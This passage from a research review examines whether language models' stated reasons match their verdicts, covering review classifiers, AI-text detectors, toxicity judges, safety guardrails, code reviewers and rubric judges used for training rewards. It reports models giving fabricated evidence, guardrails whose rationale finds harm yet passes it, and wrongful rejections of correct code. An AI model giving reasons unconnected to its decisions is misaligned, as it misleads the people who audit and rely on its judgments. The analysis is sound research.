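| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.7% | 1.3 / 5.1 | −1.7 / 0.1 |

A score below 0 means only that the model was less sure of its label with the explanation than without it, so the very high shares of negative scores are not contradiction rates. In the worked example, the explanation that scores −1.79 leaves the model at 60% for "truthful", so the label stands. Even a score of −5.6, Mistral's average, would not always reverse the label. It divides the odds by about 270, which would lower a model's confidence from 99.9% to 79%, although a model that was 99% sure would switch. Zhao and Daumé do not report how often the explanation would have reversed the prediction.

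Some of the drop may also be unrelated to what the explanations say. For the second round of training, the researchers sampled up to 80 explanations for each of the model's predictions. Mistral's best-scoring explanation for each review still averaged −2.1 on the hotel reviews and −2.8 on the product reviews. A model that classifies reviews well should usually find a reason that favors its own label in that many attempts, so Mistral probably became less confident whenever any text came between the review and the label, because it had been trained to answer directly. Scoring a neutral sentence in place of the explanation would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control.

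The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Zhao and Daumé scored the same explanations with three differently worded prompts and consider the results relatively robust. Agreement was weakest for Mistral, where two of the wordings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.21 to 0.33. This means those two wordings rank a pair of explanations in the same order only 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

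One of the printed examples suggests that a weakly coupled explanation can come from the prompt. A guest complains about a cramped room and ends by saying that any Holiday Inn Express has been better. Mistral labeled the review truthful and gave as one reason that recommending another hotel is "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". The explanation scored −2.7. Zhao and Daumé attribute the score to how often mentions of other hotels go with the deceptive label. But the prompt included a sample explanation, about a different hotel, that contains the same phrase. Mistral may have given this reason because it was in the prompt, regardless of what led it to the label.

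#### Training for higher scores

The second round of training used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of texts and makes a model more likely to write the preferred one. The preferred explanations were those with high PEX scores. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points in all six cases.

Part of this gain may come from restating the label. Of the two post-training explanations printed in the paper, one opens with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and the other introduces three main reasons why the review is deceptive. The earlier explanations of the same reviews begin with the reasons. Because PEX measures how much an explanation raises the probability of the label, naming the label is an easy way to score well. Chan and colleagues identified this weakness in consistency scores generally.

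To check whether the new explanations were also more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained student models to imitate the original ones. Each student was given 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's labels and explanations, then predicted the original model's labels for new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the new explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher in F1 than students trained on the old ones. This shows that the new explanations were more informative. But the original models were usually right, so an explanation that helps a student identify fake reviews will also help it match the original model's labels, even if the original model identifies them in some other way.

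Zhao and Daumé also argue that an inconsistent explanation must be unfaithful, because a faithful one has to account for why the model chose this label over the other. This claim seems too strong. If positive language made a model more likely to choose "deceptive", an explanation that cites it is faithful, even if the model would also have cited it to support "truthful".

### Words for and against a label

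PEX uses the model's own probabilities to determine what an explanation supports. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used a separate and much simpler model. The explanations came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which labeled texts from three public datasets and explained each label. It correctly labeled 96.5% of the film reviews from IMDB, which are positive or negative; 84.7% of the news items from AG News, which cover four topics; and 96.9% of the short texts from WikiOntology, which describe things such as albums, companies and films in 15 categories.

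Patil then trained linear classifiers on the same datasets. A linear classifier has a fixed weight for each word and label, and it reaches a decision by adding up the contributions of the words in a text. For a word $f$ in a text $x$, the contribution to label $c$ is

$$\text{TFIDF}(f, x) \times \beta_{c,f}.$$

The first factor is large when a word is frequent in this text but rare in others. The second, $\beta_{c,f}$, is the weight the classifier learned for that word and label. A word is a supporting cue for the label if its contribution is positive and a contradicting cue if its contribution is negative.

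An invented film review reads, "A wonderful, charming cast wasted in a dull, lifeless film." A linear classifier would probably label it negative, with "wasted", "dull" and "lifeless" as supporting cues and "wonderful" and "charming" as contradicting ones. If DeepSeek-R1 also labels the review negative and explains that the film is dull and lifeless, it cites two of the three supporting cues and neither of the contradicting ones.

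For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest cues of each kind (pairs of adjacent words could count as cues too) and checked which of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the average percentages with cues from one type of linear classifier, logistic regression:

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting cues cited | Contradicting cues cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | Right | 51.5 | 12.0 |
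| | Wrong | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| AG News | Right | 53.4 | 15.4 |
| | Wrong | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| IMDB | Right | 27.7 | 13.0 |
| | Wrong | 21.2 | 19.8 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations cited fewer supporting cues and more contradicting ones. The same was true when Patil took the cues from a second type of linear classifier, and the difference also held up with the top three or top seven cues. With the second classifier's cues, explanations of wrong labels on IMDB cited slightly more contradicting cues (20.5%) than supporting ones (18.8%). (The WikiOntology figures are less certain than they look. DeepSeek-R1 should have made about 2,200 errors there, but the paper's confidence intervals are so wide that they may rest on only a few dozen.)

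The paper generally describes the cues as evidence against the predicted label, but in its detailed procedure that label is the linear classifier's prediction, not DeepSeek-R1's. The two predictions can differ, and are especially likely to when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, so the result doesn't establish that DeepSeek-R1's explanations tend to argue against its own label in those cases.

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels the invented review positive and explains that the cast is wonderful and charming. The explanation fits the verdict, though the verdict is wrong. But the linear classifier still labels the review negative, so the explanation cites both contradicting cues and no supporting ones. By Patil's measure, it looks like a rationale that lists only evidence against its verdict.

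A further experiment suggests that this happened often. Patil removed different kinds of words from the AG News texts and had DeepSeek-R1 label the texts again. Compared with removing random words, removing the contradicting cues corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. If those cues had been evidence against the wrong labels, DeepSeek-R1 should have kept those labels without them. Removing them corrected errors instead, so many of the cues had probably contributed to the wrong labels. When an explanation cites such a word, that word may be what misled the model.

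The supporting cues mattered less. Accuracy was 84.7% on the original texts, 84.75% with the cues removed, and 85.37% with random words removed. News items usually contain several words that indicate their topic, so DeepSeek-R1 could probably still classify an item without the strongest few.

The averages also don't show how the cited cues are distributed. If explanations cite 20% of the contradicting cues, each explanation might cite one cue in five, or a fifth of the explanations might cite every cue and the rest none. Only the second pattern would suggest one-sided rationales. Matching words is also a crude method, because it misses an explanation that calls the film "boring" when the cue is "dull", and it counts one that mentions "wonderful" only to dismiss it.

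Patil says that the cues come from another model, so citing them does not show that DeepSeek-R1 used them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* instead compares a model's explanations with attributions, which are scores that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to that model's decisions. The paper presents a large collection of decisions, explanations and attributions, and reports that preference training brought explanations closer to the attributions without reducing the models' accuracy. Attributions are only estimates, but they concern the model that wrote the explanation.

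### A detector whose reasons always match its label

The AI-text detector in *READER* has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a passage, writes a few sentences of reasons, and then labels the passage AI or HUMAN. It labeled 95.3% of 9,600 test passages correctly.

From the start, the detector's training favored reasons that supported the label. The researchers first discarded prompts that often produced reasons that didn't, then had GPT-5 label passages and give reasons. They kept only outputs with the correct label (72%) and the required format, which left 19,684 examples for the detector to imitate. They then used reinforcement learning on 77,103 passages that had labels but no reasons.

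In the first of the paper's two coupling checks, every rationale named the same label as its verdict. If the check covered all 9,600 test passages, the true mismatch rate for similar text is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt tells the model to end its reasoning with its decision. A typical rationale ends with a sentence such as "Therefore I judge this text as HUMAN", and the verdict HUMAN follows almost immediately, so the check mostly compares two copies of the same word. It does rule out the mismatch that Li and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B, where the reasoning ended with one answer and the reply gave another. But a rationale could describe many human quirks in a passage, conclude that the passage is AI, and still pass the check.

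#### Recovering the verdict without the label words

The second check addresses this problem and would also work on an LLM judge. The researchers deleted the words "AI" and "HUMAN" from each rationale and used BERT, an older language model, to turn the remaining text into a list of numbers. They then used logistic regression to predict READER's verdict from those numbers. If the reasons often supported the opposite verdict, these predictions would often be wrong.

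| Rationales | Verdict recovered, label words kept | Verdict recovered, label words removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.97% | 99.82% |
| READER was right | 99.97% | 99.87% |
| READER was wrong | 98.90% | 97.80% |

The classifier can almost always identify the verdict from the reasons, even without the label words, and it does nearly as well when the verdict is wrong. Users therefore can't expect the reasons to reveal a mistaken verdict. The classifier failed on about one in 45 wrong verdicts, compared with one in 770 correct ones. Some of these failures may be real mismatches between the reasons and the verdict, but they may also be the classifier's own errors.

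The classifier can achieve high recovery even when the arguments are poor, as long as READER uses different vocabulary for the two labels. In the printed examples, READER's rationales for AI text use words like "generic" and "polished", while those for human text use words like "spontaneity". One rationale for an AI verdict mentions an "algorithmic tendency", which would reveal the label even after the deletions.

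Like the positive language in the hotel review, a single reason can be cited for either verdict. READER labeled a film review AI partly because its tone was "conversational with colloquialisms". It labeled a short story about two roommates HUMAN partly because of its "colloquial sentences and a personal conversational tone". Both verdicts were right. Each rationale also gives other reasons, and the classifier may tell the verdicts apart by these or by how READER phrases the shared one.

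Different models can likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same feature. In another short story, about a man named Dallas who goes on vacation to Florida, READER and GPT-5.2 both noted the very simple sentences. READER took them as typical of casual human writing, and GPT-5.2 as a sign of a template. A person wrote the story, so READER was right, but its rationale fit its verdict no better than GPT-5.2's did.

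Some of the evidence is also false. READER correctly labeled a short review of cat food as AI and cited an inconsistency between "praising taste" and "emphasizing convenience". The review is about allergies, health and the cats' coats, and mentions neither taste nor convenience. READER also correctly labeled another passage as AI, but cited the repetition of a phrase that appears only once. These rationales support their verdicts and would pass both checks, but a teacher who used them to accuse a student of cheating would be citing evidence that doesn't exist.

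#### Whether the verdict needs the reasons

Neither check shows that the reasons produced the verdict, since READER may have settled on a label before writing them.

When asked only for a verdict on whether a text was written by a human or an AI, READER was right 94.3% of the time, one percentage point less than when it also gave reasons. Before reinforcement learning, it was right 71.0% of the time without reasons and 81.2% with them. This suggests that the finished detector can classify text about as well without writing reasons. It doesn't prove that the detector ignores its reasons when it does write them, since it could reach the same label in different ways under the two prompts.

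A more direct test would replace READER's reasons with ones for the opposite label, leave out the sentence that states the decision, and see whether the verdict changes. This would still measure only one aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard and that existing tests capture different notions of it.

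## Content moderation and other accept-or-reject decisions

Many of the decisions that companies give to language models have two outcomes, such as keeping or removing a comment, or approving or rejecting a piece of code. An argument against one outcome is an argument for the other, so a rationale that contradicts its verdict should be easy to recognize. However, much of the research on these decisions measures something weaker than contradiction.

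### Whether a model stands by its reasons

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal and colleagues asked models whether texts were toxic, then asked whether the models' own reasons were good enough. They tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B. The texts came from five public datasets, 1,024 from each, and included online comments, social media posts and machine-written passages. Most were toxic. The test has three stages:

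1. The model says whether the text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. The model sees the text, the verdict and the full list, and says whether the verdict needs any further reason. It should say no.
3. If the verdict was "toxic", the model sees one reason at a time and says whether the verdict needs another. It should say no, because one kind of harm is enough to make a text toxic. If the verdict was "non-toxic", it sees the list with one reason missing. It should say yes, because a text is safe only if every kind of harm is absent.

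At the second stage, Llama 70B stood by its full list 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the wording of the question. Llama 8B did so 34% to 67% of the time, and Ministral almost never. The third stage gave these percentages of desired answers, as ranges across the datasets:

| Model | Said a single reason was enough for "toxic" | Said a list with a reason missing was not enough for "non-toxic" |
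|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1–3 | 5–7 |
| Llama 8B | 73–81 | 12–28 |
| Llama 70B | 8–30 | 1–9 |
| Ministral-8B | 0 | 44–73 |

Ministral's high figures in the last column mean little, because it tended to generate requests for more reasons regardless of the verdict. The two weakest models in the middle column often failed to answer whether a reason was enough and instead repeated that the text was toxic.

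Mothilal and colleagues conclude that even Llama 70B does not understand how individual reasons relate to a verdict. But their first prompt asked for reasons that were "jointly sufficient", and reasons can be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. A model that accepts its full list of reasons but rejects most of them individually may be applying a stricter standard for toxicity than the researchers do.

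One of Llama 8B's answers, about an angry comment on Eddie Lampert, is harder to defend. The writer blamed Lampert for the loss of a spouse's pension. Llama 8B labeled the comment toxic and gave four reasons. The first was that the comment called Lampert a "bastard" who should be "drawn and quartered". The third was that mentioning the lost pension could evoke frustration, in a tone that blamed Lampert. When given each reason separately, the model labeled its best reason, the first, insufficient to make the comment toxic and the much weaker third reason sufficient.

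The paper scores such answers for a "toxic" verdict with a measure called reason sufficiency:

$$\text{RS} = w \cdot C \cdot (1 - I).$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the model rates the reason as enough, 0.5 if its answer is doubtful and 0.1 if it rates the reason as not enough. $C$ is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from its token probabilities. $I$ is high if the model then adds reasons that have high confidence and differ from the original ones. The first Lampert reason scored 0.04 and the third 0.80. Llama 8B upheld most single reasons but averaged only 0.36 because it usually added new ones. The other models averaged 0.10 or less.

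None of these scores measures how often the reasons contradict the verdict. In the later prompts, the model receives the verdict and has to judge how well the reasons support it, so it never has to reconsider whether the text is toxic. Each stage is also a separate conversation, so the test mostly compares one output with another.

One mismatch occurs within a single output. At the second stage, when the question was about reasons in the text itself, 46% to 62% of Llama 8B's responses indicated that no further reason was needed, but at least 80% gave further reasons. On every dataset, then, at least about 30% of responses must have done both. This is a mild inconsistency, since the extra reasons supported the same verdict and the prompt had asked for any that the model could find.

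In one of the paper's examples, Ministral gave a reason that is false of the text it was judging. The text said that the idea of science as "a male endeavor" is scientifically sound. Ministral judged it non-toxic, and one of its reasons was that the text made no generalizations based on gender. That reason supports the verdict, so an auditor who read only the output would find nothing wrong. None of the paper's examples includes a reason that argues for the opposite verdict.

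### Guardrails that find harm and let it through

A guardrail is a model that screens what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. Some guardrails write a rationale before giving a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the rationale and verdict within a single output and distinguishes two failures. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harmful risk but the verdict is "safe", so the guardrail lets harmful material through. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports treating the text as harmless but the verdict is "unsafe", so the guardrail blocks a legitimate user.

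Both failures are contradictions as defined here. The paper's introduction describes the second more loosely, as an "unsafe" verdict whose rationale does not justify blocking, which would also cover a rationale that is merely vague. Wang and colleagues found both failures in a guardrail they had fine-tuned to write rationales, so that training did not ensure that its verdicts matched its rationales.

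Their main score is harder to interpret. It combines two ratings from a judge:

$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}.$$

$S_{\text{pg}}$ rates how well the rationale applies the safety policy, and $S_{\text{de}}$ rates whether the verdict follows from the rationale. Only $S_{\text{de}}$ measures coupling. A guardrail whose rationale misapplies the policy loses points even if its verdict follows from that rationale. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on user prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39 with the full method, but this doesn't show how many contradictions it removed.

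The finding that outputs with lower scores also had less accurate verdicts has the same problem. A misapplied policy would lower both the score and the accuracy even if every verdict followed from its rationale, so the finding does not show that a contradiction is a useful sign of a mistake.

To improve consistency, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the correct verdict for each text and had it write a rationale. They discarded examples where the rationale misapplied the policy or did not lead to the verdict, and trained the guardrail on the rest. They then located the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) that mattered most for writing the rationale and those that mattered most for giving the verdict. Further training kept the activity of both groups close to the pattern in the most consistent examples.

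In the paper's chart, filtering the examples reduced both kinds of failure, and the second step reduced them further. However, direct preference optimization, the method Zhao and Daumé used on review classifiers, gave a higher consistency score on user prompts (9.65 against 9.36) but a slightly lower F1 (80.7% against 81.6%).

A guardrail's explanation can also agree with its label when both are wrong. *RealGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a moderation model wrongly labels a chatbot's response unharmful and explains that the response contains no harmful content. The paper tests whether explanations support their labels by having a second model predict the label from the explanation. The second model may also consult the conversation, which helps when the explanation refers to something in it. But if the explanation is vague, the second model could work out the label from the conversation,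 which would make the explanation look more informative than it is.

### Accepting and rejecting code

Code review offers a cleaner test, because researchers can know in advance whether the code is right. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked them whether each solution met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix.

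Jin and Chen then asked GPT-4o to mark each explanation as consistent with its verdict, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code itself. For each contradiction, GPT-4o also recorded whether it was a "no" whose rationale argues that the code is right or a "yes" whose rationale argues that it is wrong. This method measures contradictions more directly than the toxicity test does, and the "unclear" option keeps vague rationales from inflating the count.

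The third prompt, however, makes a contradiction unlikely when the verdict is "yes". The verdict comes first, followed by the instruction, "If your answer was NO, explain why the code does not meet the requirement." A model that answers "yes" therefore has no rationale to write that could contradict its verdict. After a "no", the model has to look for a fault even if the code has none.

Jin and Chen took 4,190 rationales that language models gave for rejecting correct code and sorted them by main complaint. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong. In 14% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% it misread the task. So in at least 87% of these cases, the model alleged a fault that would have justified the rejection if it had been real. The models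 may have withdrawn some of these complaints later in the rationale, which this sorting would not reveal, but most of the wrong rejections still seem to have come with rationales that matched them.

Asking for an explanation also changed the verdicts. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and offer a fix. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so if GPT-4o kept to that order, the request for an explanation was enough to change the verdict before any explanation was written. The effect varied by model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three figures were 26%, 23% and 34%.

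### Contradictions beside correct verdicts

The two GPT-5-mini outputs that Ekekezie reports, one about a thermostat and one about a subscription, also come from an accept-or-reject decision and show why it matters which outputs an auditor reads. The model had to rule on a grader's criticism of a draft. This task imitates part of a draft-verify-revise pipeline, where one model writes, a second checks and a third revises.

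All ten scenarios depend on how the word "previous" is interpreted. In the scenario about a patient's dose, the right dose to return to is the current 20 mg, but the patient's record has the field "Previous Dose: 15mg". In one version, the draft correctly gives 20 mg and the grader objects that it should be 15 mg. The model under test should reject the objection.

The thermostat scenario has the same structure. GPT-5-mini reasoned that reverting means undoing the proposed adjustment and described the setting in the "previous" field as historical, but it accepted the grader's objection in its verdict. The required format put the rationale first, so the model had written the opposite conclusion before it gave the verdict. In a real pipeline, a program that read only the verdict would pass the bad correction on to the reviser.

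Ekekezie did not measure how often rationale and verdict diverged. Another model, Kimi K2.6, read the rationales for the 2,383 wrong verdicts (out of 12,600) and recorded which reading of "previous" had determined each verdict. It attributed 9 of the 1,310 wrong verdicts on correct drafts to the right reading. That reading should lead a model to reject the grader's objection, so these nine rationales may contradict their verdicts. The thermostat output is one of them. GPT-5-mini produced all nine, eight of them at its low reasoning setting, where it made 200 rulings on correct drafts.

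Nine is an unreliable count of contradictions, though, because a model can understand "previous" correctly and still misread the draft. Kimi K2.6 also had to choose one of the two readings even when a rationale clearly supported neither, so it may have put some contradictions in the other group.

In a much larger group, 1,128 of the 2,383 cases (47%), the rationale stated the right reading and then set it aside. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote that returning to the current software version would be correct in a real deployment, but it agreed with the grader because the draft had called that version "previous" and the user's prompt labeled it "current". This is a poor reason, but it does lead to the verdict. An auditor who searched only for statements favoring the other verdict would wrongly call it a contradiction.

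Kimi K2.6 did not read the rationales beside the 10,217 correct verdicts, some of which will have contradicted their verdicts. When there are only two outcomes, a model that reasons to the wrong one and then contradicts itself gives the right verdict, as happened in the subscription output. With four options, the same contradiction would often produce another wrong answer.

Suppose that two models each make 1,000 rulings, and that each contradicts its own rationale 2% of the time, whether or not the rationale is right. One model usually reasons well and the other usually reasons badly:

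| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales that reach the right conclusion | 900 | 300 |
| Contradictions beside wrong verdicts | 18 | 6 |
| Contradictions beside correct verdicts | 2 | 14 |
| All wrong verdicts | 116 | 692 |
| Contradictions as a share of wrong verdicts | 15.5% | 0.9% |

An auditor who reads only the rationales that accompany wrong verdicts finds most of the strong model's contradictions but greatly overestimates their rate. With the weak model, the auditor misses 14 of the 20 contradictions and underestimates the rate. GPT-5-mini was closer to the weak model when it produced the subscription output. At its minimal reasoning setting, it gave the right verdict on only 21.5% of cases of that type. To find the true rate, an auditor also has to read the rationales that accompany correct verdicts.

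## Rubric judges whose critique does not support their verdict

Some LLM judges assess an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and decide whether it meets each one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested several ways of asking for these decisions. Among other things, they measured how often a judge's rationale, which they call a critique, supports its verdict.

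In the standard setup, a rubric judge sees a question, an answer and one criterion, and returns an explanation followed by "true" if the answer meets the criterion or "false" if it doesn't. In an example from the prompt, a user asks whether to go to the hospital if unconscious, and the answer is to stay at home "until you magically get better". The criterion is that the answer tells the user to go to the hospital, so the judge should explain that it doesn't and return "false".

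The verdicts then become a reward for training another model. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and verdict $z_k$, the reward for answer $o$ to question $x$ is

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{true}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a "true" verdict and 0 for a "false" one. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

Suppose a rubric for a question about iron tablets gives 5 points for warning about nausea, 3 for stating the right dose and −2 for being overly verbose. A concise answer that meets the first two criteria should earn (5 + 3)/8 = 1. The judge should return "false" on the last criterion because the answer isn't verbose. But it might write "The response is concise" and then return "true", as if "true" meant "good". The reward would fall to (5 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.75, even though the critique was right. The judge's prompt includes a warning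 about this mistake, with examples, but the paper doesn't report how many of the mismatches involved criteria with negative points.

During training, the model writes eight answers to each question and becomes more likely to write the ones that earn above-average rewards. The critique affects the reward only through the verdict, so a contradiction like the one above could make the model less likely to write a good answer.

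The two judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about seven times as many parameters. Each judged answers from two even smaller models in medicine and in science, for a total of eight settings.

### What the auditor counts as support

Zhang and colleagues measured critique-verdict consistency using answers and judgments saved from training. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. The consistency rate is the share of judgments that passed this check.

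The auditor's instructions are to fail not only a critique that contradicts the verdict but also one that doesn't justify it or is too vague to support it. If the verdict is "true", the critique has to support every required part of the criterion, while for a "false" verdict it only has to identify one part that the answer lacks, contradicts or covers insufficiently.

Take the criterion "Tells the patient to stop the tablets and see a doctor if a rash appears". The instructions would probably lead to these rulings on some invented judgments:

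| Verdict | Critique | Ruling | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The answer says to stop the tablets and see a doctor. | Consistent | No |
| True | The answer says to see a doctor. | Inconsistent | No, only incomplete |
| True | The answer deals with the rash appropriately. | Inconsistent | No, only vague |
| True | The answer never says to stop the tablets. | Inconsistent | Yes |
| False | The answer says to see a doctor. | Inconsistent | No, only one-sided |
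| False | The answer never says to stop the tablets. | Consistent | No |

A count of inconsistent rationales can include many that are unclear rather than contradictory. In their study of code review, Jin and Chen counted both kinds as inconsistent. Contradictions made up 61 of the 63 inconsistent rationales in GPT-4o's own reviews, but only 147 of the 313 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Each model produced roughly 2,800 outputs, so the contradiction rate was about 2% for GPT-4o and 5% for Gemini.

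GPT-4o's and Gemini's contradictions also mostly ran in opposite directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected code that its rationale defended, while in 88% of Gemini's, it accepted code that its rationale criticized. An auditor that is stricter about one verdict than the other can therefore treat two models unequally.

Zhang and colleagues' bar charts include consistency rates of 93.2% and 85.2% for medical answers, so the auditor failed about 7% of the judgments in one condition and 15% in another. These failures include incomplete and vague critiques, and Zhang and colleagues do not report what share were contradictions. They also report no human check of the auditor's rulings.

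### True/false verdicts and ratings

In one comparison, the judges rated from 0 to 10 how well an answer met each criterion, instead of returning "true" or "false". True/false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques in seven of the eight settings.

This doesn't show that ratings produce more contradictions, because a rating can also fail by being too high or too low. Suppose a critique says that the answer tells the patient to see a doctor but not to stop the tablets. Both a verdict of "false" and a rating of 5 fit this critique, but the auditor might fail an 8 as too generous or a 1 as too harsh. A true/false verdict can't express these differences of degree. Under its instructions, the auditor should allow small variations in ratings but count "a materially different degree of satisfaction" as inconsistent.

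The comparison may also mix the effect of the format with the effect of whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. In the printed templates, the true/false judge explains first, while the rating judge gives its score first. Giving the verdict first usually raised consistency in this study. If the judges followed the templates, ratings did worse despite the more favorable order.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hypothesizes that judges evaluate an answer with the same internal mechanisms whatever the output format, then convert the result with mechanisms specific to that format. If so, a critique could reflect a sound evaluation, but the conversion could still produce the wrong score. The consistency rates can't test this explanation, because a judge with a wrong critique and a right score would fail the audit in the same way.

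### Critiques before and after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the true/false judge's output, putting the verdict before the critique. Consistency rose in seven of the eight settings. If the order made no difference and the settings were independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. But the settings share two judges and an auditor, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same result from eight independent settings would be.

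Even if the effect is real, it is hard to interpret, because consistency means something different in each order. If the critique comes first, consistency means that the verdict fits the reasons already given. If the verdict comes first, the judge can write whatever critique defends it, so a judge that chose every verdict at random and then argued well for it would be 100% consistent.

One could test this by giving the judge the opposite of its own verdict and asking for a critique, but the study did not. If the critiques supported the reversed verdicts just as well, high consistency would be weak evidence of why the judge chose the original ones.

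The verdict-first judges had the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, measured against majority-vote labels from three stronger models. They recognized more of the cases that deserved credit than the critique-first judges did, but they also gave credit more often where it wasn't deserved. This looks more like a shift toward leniency than a general improvement in judgment.

The shift probably doesn't explain why verdict-first judgments were more consistent. Unless the rubric consists largely of faults, most favorable verdicts are "true" verdicts, which the auditor judges more strictly, so the shift would tend to lower consistency. The length of the critiques could matter more. The verdict-first template asks for a "brief justification", while the standard one asks for an explanation without mentioning length. A short critique leaves less room for remarks that go against the verdict,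 although it is also more likely to be vague.

Verdict-first judgments also changed least, in seven of the eight settings, when the researchers added an instruction to demand direct evidence or one to accept reasonable indirect support. The researchers treat this as robustness, which is reasonable when the evidence is clear. But in borderline cases a stricter rule should change some verdicts, and a judge that ignored the rule would get a perfect robustness score.

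Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, an inaccurate critique can sway the verdict. That could explain why verdict-first judges often trained better models, a result described below. But it doesn't explain why they were more consistent, since a verdict swayed by a bad critique still agrees with it. The critique-first judgments that failed the audit must include some where the critique didn't sway the verdict or was too vague to do so.

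For GPT-OSS-20B, "verdict first" may describe only the order of the visible output. It is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the criterion before writing the verdict or the critique.

### Judging all the criteria at once

Judging each criterion separately takes many calls to the model. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for a critique and verdict on each criterion takes fewer, but it substantially lowered the consistency of Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-OSS-20B's results were mixed, with no clear decline.

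Batching also made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient. It returned "true" more often at every position in the rubric, and the increase was much larger for criteria near the beginning and middle than near the end. This is a little surprising, because if a run of "true" verdicts made the next one more likely, the increase should have grown toward the end of the list.

Part of the drop in consistency could come from the audit. If a judge returns "true" more often, more of its critiques have to support every part of a criterion. A judge that covers a long rubric in one reply may also write shorter critiques, which are more likely to be incomplete or vague. The paper does not separate these possibilities from real contradictions.

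However, accuracy also fell in seven of the eight settings, so the audit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on research reports and coding tasks, likewise found that batching saves effort but lowers accuracy. In that study, weaker judges were also more sensitive to prompt changes.

### Better judgments and better models

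A judge whose critiques support its verdicts might seem the better choice for training. The results only partly agree. Zhang and colleagues trained models with each judge and had GPT-OSS-120B score their answers on four test sets. They made 16 comparisons between true/false verdicts and ratings, and ratings produced the higher average score in 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won seven of eight, although its ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four of its settings. (The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because a rating one point away from the reference still gets 90% credit.)

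Ratings probably helped because they distinguish between answers that would get the same true/false verdict. If one answer meets a third of a criterion and another meets two-thirds, both get "false", but their ratings might be 3 and 7. The training method learns only from differences in reward among the eight answers to a question, so it learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

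In the comparison of orders, consistency and training results moved together more often. Verdict-first judges produced the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. The advantage was clearest with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. These are the scores of the smaller trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with that judge:

| Test set | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
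| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| RaR-Medicine | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
| ResearchQA (science and other fields) | 0.371 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| RaR-Science | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.346 |

On three of the four test sets, most of the improvement appeared even when the judge wrote no critique. So the benefit seems to have come mainly from not writing a critique before the verdict, and less from adding a supportive one afterward. However, many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which on HealthBench was 0.006 for the critique-first scores and 0.005 for the verdict-first scores.

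Ties don't explain this result. When Qwen2.5-3B judged Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, verdict-first judgments produced more tied pairs than critique-first ones in both medicine (43.7% against 36.3%) and science (33.9% against 32.5%), but training on them still gave the better model.

When Qwen2.5-3B judged Qwen3-1.7B's science answers, batching raised the share of tied pairs from 26.3% to 63.6%, and all eight answers received the same reward in 33.8% of the groups. Yet the trained model's score on RaR-Science fell only from 0.516 to 0.494. Batching gave the higher score in six of the 16 comparisons.

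Judges can be useful without writing critiques. In a separate experiment, a judge read several answers to the same question, gave each a single score from 0 to 100 and selected the best. This raised the average result by 7.8 points with four answers to choose from and by 17.2 points with 40, compared with taking one answer.

### How an auditor's mistakes change the rate

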